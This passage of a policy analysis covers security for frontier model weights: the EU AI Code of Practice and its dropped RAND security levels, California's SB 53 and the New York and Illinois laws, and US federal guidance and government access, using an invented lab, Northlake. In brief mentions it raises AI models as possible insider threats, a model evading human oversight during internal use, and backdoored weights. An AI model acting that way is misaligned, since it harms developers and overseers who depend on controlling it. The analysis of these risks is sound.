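Northlake would have a weak case for declaring confidential computing inappropriate for its old chips and doing nothing else. The Code lists confidential computing only "as appropriate", but that qualifier applies to the measure, not to the objective, and the appendix requires protections that achieve each objective. The Code's rule on interpretation, which favours reducing systemic risk, also counts against this reading.

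A replacement can also be stronger than the original. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a device built only to hold and run model weights. It would have fixed functions and no operating system, so an attacker would have far less software to exploit. The proposal is for sensitive national security settings where trusted execution environments are not secure enough. Such a device would clearly qualify as an alternative, and the Code's recitals encourage signatories to find more efficient ways to achieve equal or better security. But the device is still a proposal, so a signatory cannot count on it for a model it is releasing now.

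### How the drafters dropped RAND's levels

The Code leaves the choice of attackers to the provider, but an earlier draft specified them. The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024, with safety and security protections combined in a single measure. Respondents asked for something more concrete. The next version appeared in December and is available as *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It had a separate security commitment, under which signatories would protect unreleased weights against well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". The draft encouraged them to meet SL4 or above if they expected attacks by states. It also listed measures that every signatory had to include, and suggested a target of applying them to 100% of the copies. The drafters wrote that they expected feedback on the security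 level.

The drafters reported feedback that the measures were too prescriptive. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) took what it called an "outcome-based approach". The Commission unveiled this draft on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It made SL3 "or equivalent" the required result and turned the lists of measures into illustrative examples. It also made the rule on states stricter. Signatories who reasonably foresaw attacks by RAND's fourth class of attacker, which includes state-sponsored groups, would have to research and implement protections in line with SL4. The draft also added AI models to the list of possible insiders.

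The July 2025 final version removed the required level and made the lists the default again, with the rule on alternatives attached.

| Version | Required level | Attacks by states | Listed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | SL3 | SL4 or above encouraged if the signatory expects them | Required |
| Third draft, March 2025 | At least SL3 or equivalent | SL4 or equivalent required if reasonably foreseen | Examples only |
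| Final Code, July 2025 | The provider's own Security Goal, with minimum attackers | Covered only as "other expected threat actors" | Required unless an alternative achieves the objective |

The final Code gives a signatory less freedom than the third draft in how it protects its weights but more in deciding whom to protect them from, so it is not weaker in every respect. Other changes were clearly concessions. The second draft required frequent reviews by an accredited third party, while the final Code requires them only when the company lacks the expertise in-house. The second and third drafts covered unreleased algorithmic insights as well as weights, but the final appendix omits those insights. Both drafts also cited named technical standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and the American NIST 800-53 catalogue, while the final Code refers only to relevant international standards and other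 guidance.

### Whether providers should choose their own attackers

One reason to think the Code is too loose is that its minimum outside attacker has a budget of €1 million. That is less than 2% of GPT-4's estimated training cost of $78 million, and later models have needed more computing power. A government or a large competitor would have good reason to spend much more.

States are also a realistic threat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts nation-states among the actors who may want to obtain leading closed models, and cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. It reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this is only weak reassurance because a theft can go unnoticed.

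METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template based mainly on the third draft of the Code, shows what a stricter rule might look like. The template sets SL3 for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons or carry out state-level cyberattacks. It requires SL4 or higher before the company develops a model that could automate much of AI research. One scenario behind this requirement is that a top state attacker steals the model and uses it to speed up its own AI research.

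The same template also contains the best argument for flexibility. It lists as a limitation that SL4+ measures "have not yet been developed", although RAND has outlined them. Under the third draft, a leading developer that foresaw attacks by state-sponsored groups would have had to implement protections that nobody had fully developed. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) likewise notes that some of RAND's measures need more research, especially those for SL5. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in 2026.

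Providers also objected on practical grounds. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a comment in the German parliament's lobby register, called some of the draft's provisions inflexible and beyond what the Act requires. It argued that they would use up limited resources for managing risk without clear benefit. The comment was about the draft as a whole and came from parties with an interest in lighter rules. But the Code is voluntary, so a strict rule does little good if the companies it is meant for refuse to sign.

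The chairs who led the drafting, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argued more generally when explaining the second draft's safety measures that a fixed set of protections could become outdated or even counterproductive. In a statement accompanying the final chapter, which the Future of Life Institute also published, they acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but still considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. The statement does not discuss RAND's levels or explain why the drafters removed them.

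These arguments justify flexibility about which measures providers use better than flexibility about which attackers they must address. Technology changes quickly, so a list of products or techniques soon becomes outdated, but governments continue to steal valuable secrets. A rule could require a provider to address state attackers without requiring it to defeat every one.

The words "other expected threat actors" may already do this. Northlake sells one of the most capable models in the world, and the American government has told its agencies to protect such models from foreign theft. Northlake would struggle to convince the AI Office that it expects no state to try. The third draft's phrase "reasonably foresee" made it clearer that a company could not escape the rule by failing to think about the threat. "Expected" could cover only the actors the company itself expects, although the Code's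 recital on interpretation favours the stricter reading.

The final wording also puts companies that are honest about state attackers at a disadvantage. A signatory that names states in its Security Goal must put in place protections that meet the goal and explain to the AI Office how they do so, while one that leaves states out has much less to prove. If Northlake admits that it expects a top-priority operation by a major power, it commits itself to protection that RAND considered impossible in 2024.

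Northlake could use RAND's attacker classes to address this. Its security goal could name standard operations by state-sponsored groups (the fourth class), with protection against them phased in as its models improve. Northlake could also say openly that it cannot reliably stop a top-priority operation (the fifth class) and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. On a strict reading, this would still fall short of Measure 6.1, because Northlake would leave out an attacker it expects. But it would give the AI Office a more accurate picture than a goal that does not mention states.

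The minimum is still useful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers had publicly committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. The Code adds little to the range of attackers the first group had already promised to protect against, but it requires any signatory from the second group to catch up.

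The AI Office could settle much of the uncertainty without amending the Code. Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with any guidance from the office on the AI Act, and the chairs urged the office to keep issuing guidance as the technology develops. The office could remove most of the doubt about what "expected" means by stating in a short note that makers of the most capable models should expect attacks by state-sponsored groups. Updating the Code would be slower. The chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and under the third draft signatories would have to sign any update.

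Writing such guidance takes people who understand both AI and security. The chairs warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier, and called for a dedicated unit to do so. They also supported increasing the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. The office can also learn how providers interpret the duty through its August 2026 requests for information. If the answers show that leading developers have left state attackers out of their Security Goals, the office will have to decide whether protection against a €1 million attack is adequate for models that cost far more to build.

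## Writing the security disclosures that state laws require

A signatory describes its security to the AI Office in confidence. California instead requires a public document, in which the company decides how much protection to promise.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish on its website a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects. The seventh is the cybersecurity it uses to stop staff and outsiders from altering or moving "unreleased model weights" without permission. The law does not specify a class of attacker, any security measures or a test of whether the security works.

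The omission of specific standards was deliberate. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written just before the bill passed, noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk, and the state can penalise a developer that fails to publish a compliant one. A framework with no security practices would hardly fit that definition, though one that promised only passwords and a locked server room probably would. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) therefore probably goes slightly too far when it concludes that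 a company could lawfully publish a framework admitting that it does essentially nothing.

A security team that drafts only the paragraph on weights will leave gaps elsewhere, because several of the other nine subjects also affect how a company writes about its weights. The company must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, how it uses third parties to check its safeguards, and how it responds to critical safety incidents. It must also cover the risk of a model getting around human oversight during internal use.

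### How a published promise becomes enforceable

Suppose Northlake, the invented American lab, publishes this sentence in its framework: "No single employee can export the weights of a frontier model; every export needs approval from two people outside the requesting team." If the framework were purely voluntary, breaking this promise would mostly damage Northlake's reputation. SB 53 attaches three duties to this promise.

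Northlake must first implement the promise, which requires a working approval system, and then comply with it. If engineers create a shortcut before a launch so that one person can export the weights, Northlake has broken the law even if nobody steals anything. The law counts weight theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so after a theft that physically harms nobody, the broken promise may be the only violation the state can pursue.

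The third duty is to be truthful, both in the framework and elsewhere. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about implementing or complying with their frameworks. Northlake could commit a separate violation if its chief executive told a conference that the two-person rule covers every copy of the weights after an internal review had found several unprotected copies.

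A speaker has a defence if they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who relies on a recent, competent security test should have this defence even if the test missed something. An executive who sincerely believes in the two-person rule but never asked whether it works may fail the reasonableness requirement. According to the Assembly committee, legislators added this exception to address opponents' concerns.

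Each time Northlake deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising, among other things, the steps it took to fulfil the framework for that model. If Northlake is not keeping a promise in the framework, it can end up making a new false statement at every launch.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the resulting civil penalties, and nobody inspects developers routinely. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The law protects employees who report a violation if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those incidents include some thefts of weights, so many employees who guard the weights should qualify. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal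 reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. But legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who discovers Northlake's shortcut has less protection than an employee who does.

A company can still withdraw a commitment. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a developer can discard a commitment by publishing an updated policy. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, argues that developers can no longer abandon their commitments quietly. Both are right, because Northlake may drop the two-person rule but must publish the change and give a reason. The new version would not excuse earlier breaches.

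The 30 days can leave a company's published framework out of date. If Northlake drops the rule on 1 March and publishes the change on 30 March, then for most of the month its website describes a control that no longer exists. Anyone at Northlake who says during that time that the company follows its published framework risks misleading the public. Northlake can avoid this by publishing the new version before changing the practice.

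### What a developer may redact

A precise account of a company's defences would help a thief, so a developer has good reason to withhold some of it. SB 53 allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

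Northlake limits the data that can leave the servers holding its main model to half a gigabyte a day. It could disclose that a limit exists, name the team that can change it and redact the figure, explaining that a thief who knew the limit would stay just below it. The redacted figure is still part of the framework, so if engineers raised the limit to five gigabytes without amending the document, Northlake would be violating its own framework, even though outside readers couldn't tell.

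California does not require developers to send the full text to any agency, so the state would have to know that something was worth investigating, and the Attorney General would have to obtain the text during the investigation.

The redaction rules apply only to information that a company has put in the document. If Northlake wrote "we limit outgoing data appropriately" without giving a figure, it would have nothing to black out, justify or keep for five years. A company that wants to avoid scrutiny therefore has more reason to write vaguely than to redact.

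### Whether "unreleased" covers models on sale

Customers can use most frontier models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic over the internet, while the weights stay on servers that the company controls or rents. SB 53 doesn't define "unreleased", so the weights could plausibly count as released once customers can use the model, or only once the developer makes the weights public.

| Situation | "Released" means the model is on the market | "Released" means the weights are public |
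|---|---|---|
| Model in training or used only by the company | Covered | Covered |
| Model that customers use over the internet | Not covered | Covered |
| Copy licensed to one customer, who must keep it secret | Not covered | Covered |
| Weights that anyone can download | Not covered | Not covered |

The narrow reading has some support in the law. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a frontier model, and the report must state the "release date of the frontier model". To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This includes selling access over the internet, in which case the release date is presumably the day customers can first use the model. The Assembly committee also wrote of a transparency report "for each released model", apparently meaning every deployed one.

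However, these passages concern the release of a model, whereas the security clause concerns unreleased *weights*. A company can release a model as a service without releasing its weights. The drafters also defined "deploy" and used it throughout the law, so they could have written "undeployed" if they had wanted the security clause to stop applying at launch.

The purpose of the clause also supports the broad reading. Under the narrow reading, the developer's duty to describe its protections would end when it copied the weights to more servers and connected them to a public service, even though thieves would have at least as much reason to steal the model as before. Under the broad reading, "unreleased" sensibly excludes weights that anyone may download, because nobody can prevent their unauthorised transfer. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and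 it defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a developer's *storage* of a model.

Commentators mostly favour the broad reading without arguing for it. METR's (2026) comparison of the state laws and the EU Code describes the duty as covering "frontier model weights" and leaves out "unreleased". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also omits the word, referring to "model weights" in its summary of the identical Illinois clause. These omissions are weak evidence, since a summary may drop a word to save space. Morrison Foerster's summary of the New York law keeps "unreleased" but does not explain it.

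*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) criticised SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, for using "deploy" and "release" without defining either. It proposed defining "release" as making the weights and code available, and "deployment" as running a system that uses them, such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai. Under these definitions, the weights behind ChatGPT would be deployed but not released. SB 53 defines "deploy" but not "release".

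Under the same definitions, supplying weights commercially counts as a release, so the licensed copy in the table would be a released one. That would be an odd result for the security clause, because if Northlake licenses its model to a bank that must keep the file secret, the public still cannot download it, and a thief can still steal it from the bank or from Northlake. The purpose of the law favours covering both copies, but the wording supports that reading less clearly than it does for a model offered only over the internet.

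The clause's text and purpose support applying it to any frontier model whose weights are not public. A court could decide otherwise, and a developer facing a penalty would argue that the legislature should have written more clearly. Northlake can avoid most of this uncertainty by stating that its framework applies to "all frontier model weights that we have not made public". Because the law penalises developers that don't follow their own frameworks, Northlake would then have to follow its published practices for the models it sells, however a court interprets "unreleased".

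### What New York and Illinois add

The RAISE Act, as the New York State Assembly first considered it, would have set a flexible minimum. It required a protocol describing "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" for frontier models "within the large developer's control". The protections had to appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access, including by sophisticated actors, and the protocol had to be detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. The reference to the developer's control would have settled the argument about models on sale, since a developer controls the weights of a model that it offers only over the internet.

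The law firm Alston & Bird listed reasonable protections among the Act's requirements before lawmakers amended it. Americans for Responsible Innovation cited the same requirement in November 2025 as an improvement on SB 53. The amendment signed in March 2026 replaced that requirement with California's clause on unreleased weights, so New York's law no longer differs from SB 53 in the way the group described.

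New York's amended Act (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" them. A company could describe its approach as a set of principles, but it would find it harder to explain in detail how it handles stored weights without mentioning who can access them and what stops those people from copying them. New York can also penalise a developer for failing to publish a compliant document, so a vague framework could itself be a violation.

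New York gave responsibility for the Act to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which already enforces cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers. The office can adopt rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including that developers submit their frameworks. It could define "in detail" and "unreleased" by rule. It probably could not impose a minimum level of security, because the additional requirements the Act mentions all concern information.

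The signed Illinois Act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires a developer to describe its security practices, implement them and comply with them. This clause repeats California's almost word for word, and the framework duty begins on 1 January 2028. *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* (Nee, September 2026) instead says that the law requires developers to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027. Nee is right that a developer needs real safeguards, since it cannot implement practices that don't exist, but the Act lets the developer choose them.

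Illinois's main new requirement is an annual audit, also starting in 2028. An independent third party must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act that contains the framework duty. Because that section requires the developer to comply with its framework, an auditor of Northlake would have to check whether the two-person rule is followed in practice. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything Northlake has published under the Act, so it could also check the hidden data limit. To protect such secrets, Northlake may require the auditor to read documents on Northlake's premises and restrict notes and copying.

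METR describes the audit as procedural because the auditor checks whether a developer followed the required processes, not whether its models are safe. The same limit applies to security. If Northlake had promised only to review access "periodically", an auditor could confirm that it did so but would have no mandate to decide that the reviews were too rare. The Act requires auditors to have experience of employing or contracting with experts in the *safety* of frontier models, but it does not mention computer security. A developer that wants a useful audit should choose a firm with expertise in both.

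An earlier version of California's SB 53 called for a protocol written "in specific detail" and for audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's successive versions. Legislators removed both requirements, but New York and Illinois have each adopted one of them.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer describes | How it "approaches" weight security | "In detail", how it "handles" weight security | How it "approaches" weight security |
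| Minimum level of protection | None | None | None |
| Outside check on compliance | None required | None required | Annual independent audit |
| Who can see redacted text | No routine access | No routine access | The auditor |

Federal action could block all three laws. A presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York and California laws as possible prime targets. The order does not repeal the laws, so a developer still has to publish its framework until a court or Congress intervenes.

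### How to compare published frameworks

A reader comparing two companies' promises first has to find the document that binds each company. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers how it protects model weights, to meet SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go beyond the law or differ from it. California therefore cannot enforce a security pledge as part of the framework if the pledge appears only in the voluntary policy. The truthfulness rule could still apply if Anthropic made a materially false claim in that policy about how it manages catastrophic risk.

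According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, promises of stronger weight security often take effect only as a model approaches dangerous capabilities. Before SB 53, for example, Anthropic tightened protection of its weights when it released Claude Opus 4, having prepared for the possibility that upcoming models would need it (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). SB 53 requires a developer to describe its capability thresholds but lets it choose them. A reader should check who decides that a model has reached a threshold, how often the company tests for this, and whether the stronger security must be in place before then.

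After that, the wording determines how useful a disclosure is. These three extracts are invented, but they show the range of wording that the law permits.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published text | "We protect our models with industry-leading security." | "We encrypt unreleased weights, restrict access to staff who need it and log every transfer." | "We design our controls to stop organised criminal groups and our own staff. No one person can export weights. Outside testers attempt a theft every six months. Daily transfer limit: [redacted]." |
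| Attackers named | None | None | Criminal groups and insiders |
| Redactions | None | None | One figure |
| Breaches the state could prove | Very few | Unencrypted copies, unnecessary access, missing logs | A one-person export, a missed test, a higher limit than the hidden one |

Company A promises almost nothing that a court could measure. The Attorney General might argue that poor security made the phrase "industry-leading" misleading, but would first have to establish what the leading companies do. Company B makes three factual promises that an investigator could check against its systems, but readers still cannot tell from its text whether the company expects to stop a curious employee or a foreign intelligence service.

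Company C names the attackers it wants to stop, so readers can compare its aim with RAND's levels or with the minimum in the EU Code. "We design our controls to stop" criminal groups is a promise about effort, so a successful theft would not by itself prove a breach. "We will stop" them would be a guarantee that no security team should give. The statements about tests and the ban on one-person exports are more useful to a regulator, because it can check whether the company did what they describe.

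The redaction is a good sign here because it shows that Company C has set a specific limit and recorded it in a document that binds the company. Company A's page contains less information, although it looks more open because nothing on it is blacked out.

### Whether the law rewards vague promises

Company C has taken on the most legal risk of the three. If it misses one of its six-monthly tests, it has broken its framework, while Company A can cancel all its tests without breaking any specific promise. A cautious lawyer at Company C might therefore suggest deleting the sentence that commits it to those tests. An audit adds to this incentive in one respect, because it makes a broken promise more likely to be discovered but does little to expose a promise that commits a company to nothing specific.

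Supporters of disclosure reply that it makes developers answerable for what they say. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that companies would have to be publicly accountable for their commitments or face monetary penalties. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois Act to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. Even if a framework is weak, a bank choosing between models could ask Company A why it names no attackers when Company C does, and a journalist could compare this year's version with last year's.

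The comparison with securities law has limits. An investor who dislikes a company's disclosures can refuse to buy its shares, but people harmed by an attack that used a stolen model had no such choice. Investors can also rely on audited accounts, while nobody outside a developer can yet count its unprotected copies of a model. Public pressure works best through large customers, who have the bargaining power to demand better answers from developers and the staff to understand them.

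The public record may have more effect in court. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, so victims could use a framework as evidence in an ordinary negligence suit. If most large developers had published a ban on one-person exports, a company without one would have to explain why it had ignored a common precaution. The omission would be even harder to justify because developers must describe how their frameworks incorporate industry-consensus best practices. This effect depends on some companies publishing specific practices first, despite the legal risk.

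The critics are right about the incentive SB 53 creates. The law is better at holding careful companies to their promises than at getting careless companies to make them. But a developer that operates in California, New York and Illinois will probably prefer to write one framework for all three. If so, from January 2027 the framework it publishes in California will also include the detail that New York requires, and a year later an Illinois auditor will check whether the company follows it. Company A would then have to say how it protects its weights and show that it does so, but it could still choose protection that a competent criminal group would defeat.

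## Using United States national security guidance and partnerships

The federal government has not set a minimum standard for how developers protect their model weights. Its agencies publish advice and offer help to companies that want it. They can also pressure companies through government contracts and export law. A developer can legally ignore the advice or decline the help, but losing a contract or receiving an export order can immediately halt part of its business.

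### Federal advice on protecting weights

The most detailed federal advice on weights is in the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). The agency's AI Security Center wrote it with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They call weights "a particularly critical component to protect" because weights embody so much costly computing, data and research. Their main recommendations are to:

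- let only a few privileged users reach the weights, under two-person rules so that nobody can do so alone
- keep the weights in a protected vault or a separate, highly restricted part of the network
- encrypt them in storage and hold the keys in a hardware security module, a device built to guard keys
- make interfaces return only the data a task needs
- switch off unneeded communication features in the hardware, and guard against attackers who infer secrets from its power use or radio emissions
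- store an encrypted copy and a digital fingerprint of each release, and scan continuously for tampering

The last recommendation would also help a signatory of the EU Code, whose listed measures against sabotage do not cover finished weights.

Some of the advice suits small models better than large ones. The agencies suggest a hardware security module as one place to store model weights, but these devices normally hold keys and other small secrets, and a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. The agencies also do not say which attackers the measures should stop, so a company could follow every recommendation and still not know whether it had reached SL3 or SL4.

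The agencies wrote the sheet for organisations that run AI systems "designed and developed by another entity", not for frontier developers. According to the NSA's press release (NSA, 2024), the intended readers are defence contractors and the owners of National Security Systems, the networks that the government uses for military, intelligence and classified work. For design and development, the sheet refers readers to separate guidelines on the website of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

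In May 2025 the NSA and its partners published a further sheet on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems, including from deliberate poisoning. Another, published in March 2026, covers the supply chain, meaning the outside suppliers of data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and services. TechInformed reports that this sheet warns of hidden backdoors and of malware embedded in model weights, and recommends a registry of verified model versions. It is for organisations that "deploy, develop or procure" AI, so it includes developers but does not single out the makers of frontier models.

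The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, has planned something closer to what a developer needs. Its SP 800-53 is a long catalogue of security controls for all kinds of computer systems. An overlay selects the controls that suit one kind of system and adapts them. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), the institute proposes five overlays, one of them for AI developers, and counts model weights among the components to protect. (The odd title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that makes agencies write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

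By 20 October 2026 NIST had listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast), not the generative models that frontier developers sell. These developers therefore have no draft overlay for their models, but they can still pick controls from NIST's full catalogue, as the second and third drafts of the EU Code suggested.

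| Advice | Main readers | What it offers on weights |
|---|---|---|
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, April 2024 | Organisations running AI that others built | Measures for access, storage, interfaces and integrity |
| Data security sheet, May 2025 | Organisations that train or run AI | Little directly; protects the data |
| Supply chain sheet, March 2026 | Organisations that deploy, develop or buy AI | Checks for altered or malicious models |
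| NIST developer overlay | AI developers | No draft yet |

The advice reaches frontier developers mostly through their customers. Suppose Northlake, the invented American lab, licenses its model to a bank that will run the model on its own servers. The 2024 sheet addresses organisations like this bank and advises them to require a threat model from the developer, which describes likely attacks. The supply chain sheet recommends audit rights in contracts and an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components. Northlake should prepare the threat model and bill of materials before a customer asks for them.

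The licence also creates another copy of the weights that a thief could steal. The 2024 measures are only advice, but Northlake could make them binding on the bank by writing them into the contract.

### Help from the defence and intelligence agencies

President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, three days after Executive Order 14409. Its full text is in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). Section 4(c) directs the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA Director to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the country's most advanced AI. It mentions distillation attacks by name. The partnerships may include:

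- intelligence about threats
- joint red-teaming
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and digital security for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

The word "may" leaves the choice to the agencies, so a company that volunteers has no right to any particular service. But several of these services would be hard to get elsewhere. Northlake sees only the attacks that reach its own network, while an intelligence agency may learn that a foreign intelligence service is preparing an attack. An agency that hears from several developers could also spot a distillation campaign that uses only a few accounts with each.

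Vetting shows both the value and the difficulties of government help. Suppose Northlake wants to hire an engineer who will have access to unreleased weights. Northlake can check the applicant's references and criminal record. An agency might know that one of the listed employers is a front for a foreign intelligence service, but be able to tell Northlake only that it has concerns. Northlake would then have to decide without seeing the evidence, and an innocent applicant could not correct a mistake in it. Before accepting such help, a company should settle who makes the final decision and whether the applicant can challenge it.

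Section 5(e) calls for a joint strategy and guidance that set "baseline AI security practices for the national security enterprise", meaning the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Section 5(f) calls for standard methods of testing and verifying AI systems, including high-security ones. Neither section binds developers directly, but the baseline is likely to appear in these agencies' contracts with developers, because the agencies need products that let them meet it.

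All three sections set a 120-day deadline, which fell on 3 October 2026. It is unclear what the agencies delivered. The memorandum required them to form the partnerships, write the strategy and submit the testing methods for review, but not to publish anything by that date. Senior officials review the strategy before publication, and some of the testing methods may remain classified. The lack of an announcement is therefore weak evidence that the agencies missed the deadline. A developer that wants help can contact the NSA's AI Security Center, which the memorandum names as the agency's channel for the partnerships.

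### Security terms for the government's own copies

Under Executive Order 14409, developers may give the government early access to covered frontier models, which the NSA designates using a classified threshold. This access makes the government a possible source of leaks. The order, published in the Federal Register, therefore makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These requirements protect a developer's model while officials examine it, but do not tell the developer how to protect it the rest of the time.

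The US government had tested AI models before the June order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar reviews by a Commerce Department centre, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The June order gave the NSA a much larger role. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that by late August the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part.

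The order left the details to a framework, which the White House completed by its early August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. People briefed on the final version told Axios that models under review would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. A mix of administration officials would carry out the review, so people from several agencies may need access.

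Employees would also have only limited access during the 30 days, but the reports do not make clear whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, Northlake's researchers might have to stop using their newest model for a month, when they would normally be fixing its last faults, but fewer insiders could steal it. If the limit applies only to government employees, it is an ordinary insider control.

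The order also does not specify whether "access" means a copy of the weights. Northlake could hand over a copy of its 3-terabyte file, or it could keep the file and let officials send questions to a dedicated server. Officials could test the model's hacking abilities either way, provided that Northlake turned off the safeguards that make the model refuse. With a copy, they could also study the model's internal workings and test it without Northlake watching. But handing over a copy would make Northlake depend on the government's security as well as its own, and Northlake could not be sure that every copy had been deleted after the review.

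The US government has failed to protect its own secrets before. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, took many secret documents from the NSA, and in 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing the agency's hacking tools. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. If those details leak, a developer has little recourse under the order itself, because its final section creates no right enforceable against the United States.

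Northlake should therefore offer access through a server it controls and resist handing over a copy unless officials can explain why they need one. If it does hand one over, a written agreement should specify where the copy will stay, limit how many people can access it, and require proof of deletion. The agreement should also require the government to tell Northlake promptly about any suspected leak. The order allows officials and the developer to jointly choose "trusted partners" for early access, and the same conditions should apply to those partners.

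Northlake would struggle to check such an agreement against the framework. Axios reported in September that officials showed companies the text in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so those who attended are working from memory. The order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the framework being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone.

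The official gave no security reason for the secrecy. Publishing exactly where models are stored and who holds the keys would help a spy, but the government could redact those details and publish the rest, as SB 53 allows developers to do. The general terms on logging, access and deletion would be of little use to a thief, and every developer invited to hand over a model needs to know them.

The order helps developers in two less direct ways. It creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and coordinate patches, which should leave thieves fewer ways into any company. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which would cover someone who used one model to steal another. However, Congress has not provided new money for the order, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically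 request 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

### Government contracts

The government is also a large customer, which gives it influence over companies that no regulation covers. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Classified networks are closed to the public internet, so a model that runs entirely inside one must have its weights there. The government then runs a model that someone else built, so *Deploying AI Systems Securely* applies to its own staff.

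NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that neither a company nor an adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Because this is partly a rule against tampering, a supplier would need to be able to prove that the weights on the classified network are the ones the government approved, for example by comparing fingerprints.

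The clause also limits the supplier. Suppose Northlake discovers that an intruder altered its training data and that the model on a military network contains a backdoor. It could replace the weights on its commercial service within hours, but it would need the government's approval before changing the military copy. Northlake should agree on an emergency procedure in advance, including who can approve a replacement at night.

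A company that repeatedly violates the memorandum's policies can lose its contracts, including subcontracts. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year when national security requires the relationship to continue. The policies include security, reliability, lawful use and uninterrupted access, but they do not require any level of protection for a company's commercial weights. A supplier would not violate them merely by guarding its commercial model poorly, though an agency could require better protection in the contract.

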